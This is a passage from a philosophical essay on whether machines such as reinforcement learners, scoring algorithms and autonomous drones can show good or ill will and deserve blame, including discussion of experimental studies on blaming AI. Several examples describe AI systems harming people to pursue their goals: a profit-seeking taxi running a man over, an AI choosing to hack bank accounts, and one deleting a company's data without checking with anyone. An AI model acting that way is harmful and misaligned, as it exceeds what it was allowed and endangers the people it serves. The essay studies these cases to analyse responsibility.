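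The difference would matter for good will. Two care robots might behave in much the same way but learn from different signals. A nurse watches the first robot's patient and presses a button whenever he seems to be in less pain, and the robot learns to do whatever gets the button pressed. The second robot estimates its patient's pain from what he says and how he moves, and a fall in this estimate directly produces a learning signal. On the reward theory, only the second robot wants the pain to ease, even though an engineer might say that both are rewarded for relieving pain. So only the second could have good will in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, and only if it has the concept of pain.

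One could object that the line between an agent and what lies outside it is arbitrary. In people, different parts of the brain produce the reward signal and choose what to do. If we count the code that checks the pole as part of the CartPole program, the program represents the pole's position and rewards itself based on that position. Counting it this way seems reasonable for code that always runs alongside the learner, but not for the nurse. Similarly, Tesber may want profit if it calculates its own earnings, but it may want only a good score if its owner's computer just sends it one after each trip.

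### A signal or a goal?

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks it is hard to find anything in people that does both, because a teaching signal should be simple enough to be innate, while what people try to achieve in life is complex. He calls this the puzzle of reward.

One answer is that the reward consists of signals innately triggered by things like food, sex and bodily harm. This gives the learning process something simple to work with, but it seems to imply that people pursue science and love only as a means to more of these signals. It also seems to imply that the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that set them off, which researchers call wireheading. We tend to see everyday equivalents, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and we can sometimes stop ourselves.

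Another answer is that the reward consists of achieving what we want for its own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing our children flourish. But people acquire such goals, presumably by learning, and learning already requires a goal. Achieving such a goal also works very differently from a signal that registers calories. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to face the first problem, since it allows the reward system to acquire sophisticated new desires without making clear what guides this process.

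De Font-Reaulx's own solution, which he calls evidentialism, separates the two jobs. A reward signal is evidence of what he calls basic value, the quantity the mind is really trying to estimate and obtain. He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Signals from the retina update our sense of distance, but we perceive the distance, not the signals. Setting off a reward signal artificially is like creating an optical illusion, which we can disregard once we know how it works. We can also revise our estimates by thinking. If you read that a donut contains 600 calories, you may want it less without tasting it.

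The calculation in the mouse and cheese example can stay the same. In de Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden parameter determines how much basic value each outcome has, and the agent observes only signals of that value. Under standard assumptions, the usual updates eventually lead to the right estimates if the signals are correct on average, but not if they are systematically misleading. For example, an agent whose basic value depended on healthy eating, but whose signals responded to sugar, would keep misjudging the value of food however much it ate.

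So the fact that an agent learns from getting cheese doesn't show that it wants cheese for its own sake. The mouse may only have strong evidence that cheese has basic value. De Font-Reaulx offers this account for natural agents, and he treats textbook reinforcement learning as a special case in which the signal and the target are the same. A simple machine might therefore want its reward. But a more sophisticated machine that treated its reward as evidence would want something else, and we couldn't learn what from its reward function.

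De Font-Reaulx also concludes that nothing is simply an end or a means, because every motivational state tracks the basic value an agent expects. If he is right, the desire-based account of good will needs restating, since it relies on the idea of wanting something for its own sake. One could say that a person has good will if she estimates that relieving other people's suffering has high basic value, apart from anything else it leads to. This would bring the account closer to its judgment-based rivals, because an estimate of value looks rather like a judgment.

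If other people's pain never affects a psychopath's reward signals, evidentialism implies that he lacks evidence most of us have. Lack of evidence is often an excuse, so evidentialism might seem to excuse him. But he needn't be ignorant of any fact if, as de Font-Reaulx holds, there needn't be anything in the world that makes our estimates of basic value accurate. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone called Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness, and points out that we could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing was holy.

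### Choosing grapes over cheese

Even if trained agents have desires, they may not be responsible for acting on them. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no agent that works by reinforcement learning can be truly responsible for what it does. He counts an agent as responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. Like de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the argument comes from slides for a talk in May 2026, so parts of it are only outlined. For a defence of the claim that people may also be reinforcement learners, the slides cite Sripada's *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) and *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition* (2026).

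He imagines an agent that gets a reward of 10 for reaching cheese and nothing for reaching grapes. It might go to the grapes by accident, or because it hasn't yet learned where each path leads. But once it knows where everything is, and as long as it makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. The argument applies the same reasoning to good and bad actions:

1. A designer, or biology, gives the agent its reward function before it starts to learn.
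2. If the reward function favours bad actions, the agent can't knowingly and competently choose good ones instead.
3. The agent can't learn to have a different reward function, because learning means doing better by the standard that the reward function sets.
4. An agent in this position isn't morally responsible for its bad actions.

Sripada accepts that people come to care about things their genes do not specify. A boy who enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company may grow up to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and then find their victories rewarding. But something innate still guides which attachments he forms, and this is what Sripada means by a reward function fixed in advance.

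He thinks making the agent more complicated doesn't help. A larger agent may be able to deliberate and plan, but still in pursuit of the same rewards. Adding randomness only makes it less predictable. If it takes the path it considers best nine times out of ten and the other path once, it will sometimes reach the grapes, but only as a kind of malfunction.

The designer could instead let the agent *learn* its reward function by choosing from a list of candidates, but the agent would need a standard for choosing, and that standard would itself be fixed. Replacing cheese with an abstract aim such as "do whatever morality requires" doesn't help either. An agent with this aim could consider a policy of deceiving people for its own benefit, realise that it couldn't want everyone to act that way, and give it up. But an agent that started with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require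 could follow the same reasoning to the same moral principle, and the principle wouldn't move it to do anything.

A more promising reply draws on Bayesian learning, in which an agent starts with some confidence in each hypothesis and adjusts it in light of evidence. Two people who begin with very different opinions will eventually agree if they see enough of the same evidence, provided that neither starts out completely certain. Perhaps agents with different reward functions could also converge on the right aims. Sripada objects that beliefs correspond to the values and habits an agent learns, not to its reward function, which corresponds to the standard by which we measure the accuracy of beliefs. One such standard, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of her error. If she says that there is an 80% chance of rain, her penalty is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. She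 can improve her forecasts by observing the weather, but her observations can't change the scoring rule.

If de Font-Reaulx is right about reward, however, the Bayesian reply may partly succeed. His agent has beliefs about what is valuable, and evidence can change them, so it can learn what to value. But the agent would still need the right kind of signals. An agent whose signals never registered suffering would be no better off than the one whose signals tracked sugar.

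The second step of Sripada's argument is less damaging than it looks. "Competently" here means in the way that best serves the agent's reward function, and in that sense nobody can knowingly and competently act against what they care about most. Martin Luther couldn't either, but few people would deny that he was responsible for standing by his criticism of the Church.

So the argument depends mainly on the third step, that the agent can't change its basic aims by learning. But it is hard to imagine how any agent could do this. Sripada would say that any standard it used to revise its basic aims was itself fixed, and a revision guided by no standard would seem as arbitrary as a random choice. Galen Strawson argued on similar grounds that nobody is ever responsible, because one would have to be responsible for the preferences one acts on, then for the preferences behind those, and so on without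 end. Sripada wants to avoid that regress, and his argument doesn't mention it. But without it, we need some other reason to think that fixed aims excuse an agent.

The argument also rules out praise, although the intuition in the fourth step is only about bad actions. A robot that wanted only to relieve suffering, and couldn't learn to want anything else, couldn't knowingly and competently do anything cruel. Many people would admire it anyway, perhaps partly because it couldn't be cruel.

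### Manipulated people and designed machines

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä also object to the origin of a machine's aims, but they think robots differ from people in this respect. They assume that robots could one day have everything that moral agency seems to require, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because of how they got these abilities. This avoids the usual exchange in which critics name an ability that robots lack and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation.

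Their argument uses an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and happily works at it for twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has her brainwashed without her knowledge. She wakes up with Ann's values and none that compete with them. She now enjoys working all day, and on reflection she wholeheartedly approves of her new way of life. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they now have the same relevant psychology.

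On Mele's view, a value isn't authentically yours if you can't get rid of it or bring about conditions in which you could, and you didn't arrange this yourself. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a robot's most basic aims are like this. A robot may learn a great deal that its designers didn't foresee, but to get started it needs an initial aim, such as maximising a reward function, which its designers provide and it can't get rid of. By contrast, a mercenary who inherited his values from a tyrannical father might grow sick of killing, rethink his life and become a peace activist. The later *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and adds that a robot and a person can't together form a morally responsible group agent.

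One could reply that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say that a value can be compelled even if its source isn't another agent, so the source could be evolution. If Sripada is right that people may be reinforcement learners, the mercenary may have changed his way of life only because his experiences appealed to something more basic that he could never have changed. The contrast between people and robots would then be a matter of degree.

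Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, tries to say more precisely why being designed might undermine responsibility. If someone secretly restricts your options so that you can only do things that will hurt a certain person, you may still be responsible, because you may have wanted to hurt him anyway. But if someone secretly makes you *want* to hurt him, you aren't responsible. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine is like this second kind of interference. He makes an exception for companies, which are also designed, because they act through people who can choose freely. He also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom. It is unclear whether Tesber would qualify. It can make many decisions about how to maximise profit, but it can't make the most important decision about what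 to want.

### What a bad origin excuses

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, say that manipulation arguments are common in the debate about free will. According to Altehenger and colleagues, the main defenders of these arguments are concerned with whether someone deserves *harmful* blame. These defenders have the intuition that it would be unfair to make a person suffer for something a manipulator made her do. The same could be true of Tesber, but that wouldn't show that the taxi wasn't blameworthy in the attributability sense.

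Hakli and Mäkelä might have that sense in mind too. If so, Altehenger and colleagues reply, their argument is implausible. Suppose Travis, the human taxi driver who ran a man over for money, was ruthless only because evil neuroscientists had tampered with his brain. We might think it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and it would still be fitting to disapprove of what he did. The same is true of a taxi that got its aims from an engineer.

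This reply is less convincing if the tampering is temporary, as in Levy's example of the removed brain tissue, since we might then hesitate to call the ruthlessness *his*. This doubt doesn't arise for Tesber, because Tesber never had any other aims.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame*, explains that manipulation cases can mislead us because the manipulated person has been seriously wronged and we wonder whether she is still the same person. He thinks that neither the wrong nor the doubt about her identity usually bears directly on responsibility, which depends on whether she can express the kind of objectionable attitude that makes blame appropriate in ordinary cases. This helps to explain our reaction to Beth, since the dean has wronged her terribly and destroyed much of what she cared about. Nobody has done anything like this to a robot that had no values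 before its designers gave it some.

Talbert's view goes further than Altehenger and colleagues' reply, because he recognises only one kind of responsibility. He thinks that if a manipulated person can express contempt for you, you can blame her in the full sense. Applied to machines, his view would imply that you can also blame a robot in the full sense if it can express contempt or disregard.

Hakli and Mäkelä can respond with a different example from Mele, in which a devil creates an agent who has certain values from the start and can't get rid of them. This agent has no earlier values to override. In a related case of Mele's, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that, thirty years later, the man it becomes, Ernie, will think carefully and do exactly what she planned. These cases are a much closer match for robots than Beth's is, but they are also less clear, since Ernie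 grows up, reasons and makes decisions like anyone else.

The mere fact that somebody designed an agent doesn't excuse it on any of three views of what responsibility requires, although a *particular* design might. If responsibility requires a bad will, a designer can provide one. If it requires the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, she may be able to provide that too. If it requires a history of examining and revising one's own values, a designed agent could acquire that history after it was built.

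If Tesber can't come to care about anything except profit, it has a design of that kind, and R. Jay Wallace's fairness requirement would exempt the taxi from moral demands. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument and Sripada's are most persuasive as arguments for this sort of exemption from accountability and deserved punishment. To make the taxi accountable, an engineer would have to build one that could come to care about the people in its way, and such a taxi would probably have stopped for the man in the lane.

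## A biased decision algorithm: concern measured by decision thresholds

Tesber, the profit-seeking taxi, pursues a goal, but many algorithms that affect people's lives just turn a person's record into a probability and compare it with a cut-off. A court might use one to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime before his trial, and a bank might use one to estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. It is hard to see what such an algorithm could want, yet people often call these algorithms unfair, which sounds like a complaint about how they regard us.

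Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, take this complaint seriously. On their theory, fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people in one group compared with people in another, and not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on Strawson's idea that resentment and indignation respond to violations of a demand for goodwill, and on the economist Gary Becker's treatment of labour-market discrimination as a preference that employers will pay to satisfy. They argue that attitudes to fairness belong in an agent's utility function, which represents how good or bad the agent treats each outcome as being, including mistakes. The utility function therefore determines the agent's decision threshold, which is how sure it must be before it acts. An agent that applies different thresholds to different groups shows different degrees of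 concern for them.

### From costs to a threshold

Some standard decision theory shows how costs lead to thresholds. Suppose that a court's algorithm flags some defendants as dangerous, and that the court keeps those defendants in jail until their trial. The algorithm can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it flags someone who would have done nothing wrong. In a miss, it clears someone who goes on to commit a crime. Call the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that a defendant would commit a crime, then:

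- flagging him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*
- clearing him has an expected cost of *p* × *M*

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*. Adding *p* × *F* to both sides turns this into *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), so the algorithm should flag the defendant when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes have a weight of 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the algorithm then halves the weight of a false alarm for defendants from the south of the city, their threshold falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, while the threshold for northerners stays at 0.5.

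Two defendants, one from each side of the city, each have a 0.4 chance of committing a crime. For the northerner, flagging has an expected loss of 0.6 and clearing has an expected loss of 0.4, so he goes home. For the southerner, the expected loss from flagging is only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is below the 0.4 for clearing, so he stays in jail. The algorithm treats them differently only because it gives half as much weight to wrongly jailing a southerner.

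Reasoning in the other direction, from a threshold to a degree of concern, is riskier because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the weights given to the two mistakes. It would also be 0.33, or 1 / (1 + 2), if wrongly jailing a southerner counted in full but a crime committed by a southerner counted double. If the victims of these crimes mostly live in the south too, the lower threshold might even come from *greater* concern for southerners. A clinic that sends patients from one ethnic group for further tests at a lower estimated risk of cancer is probably more worried about missing a cancer in those patients. So before treating a lower threshold as a sign of indifference, we need to know whom each mistake harms.

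### Equal thresholds and unequal outcomes

Equal thresholds can still produce very unequal results. Suppose that the court's algorithm assesses 100 defendants from each side of the city, that its probabilities are accurate, and that it applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone. The numbers might be as follows:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 0.6 chance of committing a crime (flagged) | 20 | 40 |
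| Defendants with a 0.2 chance of committing a crime (cleared) | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged defendants who would have done nothing | 8 | 16 |
| All defendants who would have done nothing | 72 | 64 |
| Share of harmless defendants who go to jail | 11% | 25% |

A harmless southerner is more than twice as likely to go to jail as a harmless northerner. Many people would call this unfair. On Babic and Johnson King's view, the difference doesn't show unequal concern, because the algorithm treats wrongly jailing a southerner and wrongly jailing a northerner as equally bad. The rates differ because more of the southerners are likely to commit a crime.

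With a single threshold, the court could equalise these rates only by jailing everybody or nobody. Otherwise it would have to set a higher threshold for southerners, which would mean giving more weight to false alarms about them than to those about northerners. Someone who cares about outcomes may think this is worth doing, especially if poverty or past injustice explains why more southerners are at high risk, but their reason would be to correct an existing injustice in the city. The algorithm could be part of such an injustice without showing anyone less concern.

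### When the data are biased

The example assumed that the algorithm's probabilities were accurate. An algorithm that Amazon developed to screen job applications marked down CVs containing phrases like "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* that Amazon scrapped the algorithm and said it had never used it. They describe several ways such a bias can arise. A programmer may put it there deliberately, or the algorithm may learn to copy the decisions of biased people. It may also learn from the results of an unfair process. For example, if women leave a company sooner because of its sexist culture, an algorithm may mark women down for being likely to leave.

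Suppose a hiring algorithm accepts every applicant it gives more than a 0.5 chance of doing well in the job. A man and a woman each have a 0.6 chance, but because of misleading data the algorithm puts hers at 0.4 and rejects her. It has misjudged her chances, like the driver who reverses over a kitten without knowing it is there. But it has applied the same threshold to both applicants, so on this account it hasn't shown her less concern.

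This verdict is plausible for an algorithm that cannot check its data, but less plausible for a person. A recruiter who has a low opinion of women on thin evidence, and never looks for better, seems to show a lack of concern in what he believes. Babic and Johnson King also draw on their earlier work on moral encroachment, the idea that the moral stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs. This might allow them to hold the recruiter's belief against him even if he applies the same threshold to everyone.

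Copying biased decisions raises a different problem. Suppose that the company's past recruiters accurately judged each applicant's chance of doing well, but accepted men above 0.5 and women only above 0.67. By the same arithmetic as before, they would do this if they thought that turning away a good woman was half as bad as turning away a good man. Engineers then train an algorithm to predict whether those recruiters would have accepted an applicant, and have it accept anyone they probably would have accepted. It rejects a woman with a 0.6 chance of doing well, because the recruiters would have rejected her.

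Whether this algorithm applies equal thresholds depends on what we measure. It accepts both men and women if they have more than a 0.5 chance of *pleasing the recruiters*. But a woman needs more than a 0.67 chance of *doing well in the job*, while a man needs only 0.5. The chance of doing well seems to be the better measure, because the woman's complaint is that she has to be better than a man to get the same job. If so, the algorithm has reproduced the recruiters' unequal concern even though nobody set a different threshold for women. But the formula doesn't determine which measure to use, so the account needs a further argument for choosing one.

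### Concern without desire

According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King hold that Arpaly and Schroeder's desire-based theory doesn't apply to the algorithms they have in mind. They think such an algorithm can have tendencies to regard certain things as having evaluative significance, but they deny that it makes normative judgments in the usual sense. Altehenger and colleagues suggest that this might be a version of the judgment-based account, or something close to it.

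The reward theory of desire fits a scoring algorithm poorly. Engineers can train the algorithm by correcting its predictions, and they may stop training it before anyone uses it. It can then weigh false alarms against misses without having a learning system that treats anything as a reward. The dispositional theory of desire fits somewhat better, since an algorithm that counts wrongly jailing someone as a bad outcome has something like a disposition to avoid it. So the disagreement about whether these algorithms fit the desire-based account is partly about what desires are.

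The two accounts also differ in that fairness, as Babic and Johnson King understand it, is comparative, whereas good will is not. Imagine a court algorithm that flags anyone, from either side of the city, who has more than a 0.1 chance of committing a crime. By the formula, it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. It shows equal concern for northerners and southerners, but many people would think it shows far too little for both. Tesber is fair in the same sense, because it would have run over anybody. A complete account of an algorithm's quality of will would have to consider both how much weight it gives to people's interests and whether it weighs everyone's equally.

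Altehenger and colleagues defend only blame in the attributability sense, while Babic and Johnson King think that resentment and indignation can be appropriate too. If Gary Watson is right that resenting someone means making a demand that they can recognise, a scoring algorithm is a very poor target for resentment. Talbert's thinner notion of resentment is easier to apply to an algorithm, since it may involve only the thought that someone has deliberately and unjustifiably mistreated you. But it is a stretch to say that an algorithm does anything deliberately when it only compares two numbers.

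### The algorithm's concern or its designer's

A smoke alarm also has a threshold. Its maker has to balance the nuisance of false alarms from burnt toast against the danger of missing a fire. If a landlord fits less sensitive alarms in his poorer tenants' flats because he minds less if they die, the difference manifests his lack of concern, but nobody would say that the alarms care less about those tenants.

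An algorithm whose thresholds an engineer sets seems no different. If she enters 0.33 for southerners and 0.5 for northerners, the numbers reflect her attitude, or that of whoever gave her instructions. The concern could be the algorithm's own only if it represented the people it assesses and what its mistakes do to them, and adjusted its decisions accordingly. An algorithm with no information about what jail is like is closer to the man-eating Psychlops than to a callous judge.

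It is harder to find a person to blame when nobody chose the thresholds. Suppose a bank's system learns to minimise the bank's losses. Applicants from one district rarely complain when it wrongly refuses them a loan, so it begins to refuse them at a lower estimated risk. The managers didn't plan this and might be appalled. On the threshold account, the system now seems to show less concern for people from that district. But the costs it weighs are costs to the bank, so it is more like Kant's profit-minded grocer, and it isn't clear that it has any concern for *anyone's* plight.

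This suggests that a difference in thresholds manifests a difference in concern only if the costs behind it reflect what happens to the people affected. The bank's system may be equally indifferent to all applicants while mistreating some more than others. If the managers discover the pattern and leave it in place because it is profitable, they are indifferent too, or the bank is, if a company can have a will of its own.

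The law can apportion fault without deciding whether an algorithm has a will. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe a 2026 Colorado statute about discrimination in important decisions that certain automated systems have materially influenced. The statute divides fault between the system's developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and assigns none to the system.

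### Whether people see ill will in machines

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people blame machines and what they think machines want. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and people either fell ill or were saved by heavy rain. Participants then answered questions on a seven-point scale.

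Whether Jarvis knew mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Leaving aside the effects of the other factors, knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in how wrong participants thought the act was and about 22% in how much they blamed Jarvis. The kind of agent did not significantly affect judgments of wrongness and accounted for about 4% of the variation in blame. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human.

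People also gave similar answers about what the three agents wanted. They were more inclined to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater if he knew he would, but even then the average answer was below the midpoint of the scale. They still thought it was wrong to pollute the water knowingly, as we would expect if people object to indifference as well as to ill will.

Stuart and Kneer wondered whether participants were speaking metaphorically about the robot, so they offered more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution or "knew" it in inverted commas. Participants didn't favour these descriptions any more for the robot than for the human. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer's favourite explanation is that people look for a human to hold responsible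 once somebody has been hurt. The difference in blame was only just significant (p = .047), and each version of the story had only about 43 readers, so it needs replicating.

In one of eight studies on discrimination, Bigman and colleagues had 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human recruiter or a self-learning algorithm had given women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm, a fairly small difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants also thought that the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The effect wasn't significant in the original sample of 240, so Bigman and colleagues enlarged the sample. They found a smaller effect, of 0.26 standard deviations, in a further sample of about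 1,500 British people.

Ignorance about AI doesn't explain the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest difference between their outrage at the algorithm and at the human. The effect can also work in the company's favour. In another of the studies, 225 men thought a company less liable for intentional discrimination if an algorithm rather than a person had done the screening (49 against 67).

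The one of the eight studies most relevant to whose concern it is tested whether outrage at a biased algorithm depended on who had written it. In the study, 783 Americans and Canadians read about either a biased human recruiter or a biased algorithm. Some were told that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a firm known for treating them well. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the programmers were sexist and 4.96 when they were egalitarian, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. The sexist programmers' algorithm provoked about as much outrage as the human recruiter. People seem to have seen the programmers' attitudes in the algorithm, although they may just have been angry with the programmers.

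*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite about motives. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought that algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the journal article, but one researcher worked on both. In *For Me or Against Me?*, participants reacted less negatively to decisions that went against them when the decisions came from an AI, because they thought the AI was fairer.

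More recent experiments have participants judge both the machine and the people around it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. If the user had told it to hack, participants gave the user 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. If the user had asked it only to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. There were about 55 participants in each group, and the effect sizes were 0.96 and 0.48.

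This is compatible with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people are, if anything, more lenient towards robots, because Carro and Lagnado were comparing an AI that did something wrong with a user who had asked for something innocent. When they swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human chose to hack, the human's blame rating was 94. People therefore blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice, as Stuart and Kneer's participants did when harm occurred. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, adding a developer who had neglected safety tests reduced the blame for the user but hardly affected the blame for the AI.

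Nguyen and colleagues trained 199 Americans to assess fault as jurors would in a negligence case and gave each of them two stories about generative AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks for both stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. One participant gave 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted a company's data "without checking with anyone first". The researchers then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed it. We would expect some of this if people just scaled up everyone else's share, but in 26 of the 95 cases where this could be checked, the victim or user got more than scaling would have given them.

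One participant originally gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the deployer's fell to 30%. So a person who blames a machine doesn't always see this as another way of blaming the company behind it.

### What these judgments can show

Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people's willingness to blame machines doesn't settle whether machines are proper targets of blame. They add that blame is a social practice and that even a mistaken habit of blaming machines could come to matter morally and legally. That is a good reason to study the habit, but it doesn't make the blame fitting.

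The experiments are better evidence about what affects blame. Knowledge and perceived motives had large effects in most of these studies, as Strawson would have predicted. But when Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm to some participants in more human terms, those participants thought it more prejudiced (60 against 46) without being any more outraged. Bigman and colleagues suggest that seeing an algorithm as more human also makes people more forgiving. This may be right, but it makes the link between perceived ill will and outrage less straightforward than it seems from their other studies.

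Nguyen and colleagues found that people who thought the AI systems they use every day were more able to plan, or to feel pleasure and pain, were hardly more likely to assign fault to an AI. This seems to count only weakly against the idea that people blame only what they think can feel, because negligence is a lack of reasonable care and needn't involve a bad will, and because the participants weren't rating the minds of the systems in the stories.

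None of this helps much in choosing between desires, cares and judgments. Bigman and colleagues measured prejudice by averaging people's agreement with several statements, including that the algorithm "dislikes women" and that it "does not want to hire women for high-skilled jobs". The first describes a feeling and the second a desire, so the average doesn't show which one made people angry. To find out, researchers would have to describe an agent that has one without the other.

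A test of Babic and Johnson King's account would be easier to design. Participants could read about two algorithms that reject the same women, one because it requires a higher chance of success from women and the other because bad data lead it to underestimate their chances. If people's resentment depends on relative concern, they should resent the first algorithm more. The stories in Bigman and colleagues' studies can't show whether they do, because an algorithm could give women lower ratings for either reason.

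## An autonomous weapon: what blaming the machine would settle

A hiring algorithm can treat a woman unfairly by giving her interests too little weight, or it can just misjudge her chances. A weapon that selects its own targets can go wrong in the same two ways. Suppose an army sends a drone to attack enemy fighters near a village, and it kills a farmer carrying a length of pipe across his field. In one version, the drone's only goal in combat is to kill people, whether or not they are liable to attack (as enemy fighters usually are). It recognises the man as a farmer and fires anyway. In the other, the drone also aims to spare civilians, but it mistakes the pipe for a rocket launcher. We can call the first the indiscriminate drone and the second the careful drone.

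If machines can have intrinsic desires, as the taxi Tesber seemed to, the desire-based account implies very different verdicts on the two drones. The careful drone wants to spare civilians and killed one only because of a false belief, so it has the same excuse as the driver who reverses over a sleeping kitten. The indiscriminate drone has no such desire, and if it could easily have had one, the lack of it helps explain the farmer's death. It may also show ill will. Tesber ran a man over because stopping would have cost money, but the indiscriminate drone wants people dead as an end in itself. If a person's death is bad even when someone is justified in causing it, that is an intrinsic desire for something bad. To show ill will in this way, though, the drone would need the concept of killing a person, which a machine that only tries to make warm shapes stop moving doesn't have.

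Judgment-based accounts give similar results if an agent can treat something as a reason without being conscious of it. The indiscriminate drone treats the fact that the man is a farmer as no reason to hold its fire. On Shoemaker's account of caring, neither drone cares about anyone, because neither has emotions.

A simpler view is that neither drone has a will of its own. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) defends something close to this. It argues that autonomous weapons inherit their goals from us, so they can't commit war crimes and can only malfunction or make mistakes. Moral autonomy, on its account, would require the ability to choose the principles and goals one lives by. This is hard to dispute for one of the post's examples, the Harpy, which searches a limited area for enemy radars and presumably has no notion of a person. But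 an agent can inherit a goal and still have it, so the indiscriminate drone may still be ruthless even if its goal came from us.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can turn moral judgment into a set of rules for a computer to follow. The other is that even if somebody could, and the weapon made exactly the choices a morally perfect soldier would make, there would still be something wrong with deploying it, because it wouldn't be killing people for the right reasons.

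Purves and colleagues compare the weapon with soldiers who kill lawfully from bad motives. One soldier hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When a country whose people mostly belong to that group invades his own, he enlists and kills many enemy soldiers, obeying the laws of war but killing each of them out of hatred. Another soldier is a sociopath who hates nobody, but doesn't see harm to others as a reason against an act. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either soldier to fight. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues think it would be much worse to adopt a policy of fighting with large numbers of them. In their view, a country that relied on autonomous weapons would be doing something similar.

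They hold that acting rightly requires the right intention, an idea with a long history in thinking about just war. But Scanlon has argued that an agent's reasons usually affect what an act means, not whether it is permissible. The desire-based account leaves room for this, since it says people are blameworthy only for *wrong* actions. If the hateful soldier kills only people he is permitted to kill, his ill will makes him a worse man but doesn't make him blameworthy for the killings. Our unease might then be about him, and wouldn't carry over to a machine that hated nobody.

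Whether a weapon can act for the right reasons depends on what it takes to act for a reason at all. On one common theory, an agent acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together lead it to act. Purves and colleagues deny that machines have beliefs or desires. But if any of the functionalist theories of desire that support the case against Tesber is correct, the careful drone can hold its fire because it wants to spare civilians and believes it sees one, and so act for a good reason.

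On another theory, the agent must take something to be a reason. For Scanlon, this means having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act. Mark Schroeder (not Timothy Schroeder, who defends the desire-based account) suggests that the consideration must be salient, so that you find yourself thinking about it when you think about the act. Purves and colleagues say that machines can do neither. They may be right if such thinking must be conscious. Otherwise, they need to explain why a drone that checks every target for signs of being a civilian, and gives those signs great weight, isn't taking them as reasons.

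They add that autonomous weapons fail Markovits's test of acting for the reasons that make an act right. When the indiscriminate drone happens to hit a fighter who is about to shell the village, it acts permissibly, but for a reason unrelated to what makes the act permissible, like Kant's grocer. When the careful drone hits the same man because he is about to shell the village, it acts for the reason that justifies the attack, if it acts for reasons at all. The objection is therefore convincing against the indiscriminate drone on any theory, but against the careful drone only on theories that deny it acts for reasons.

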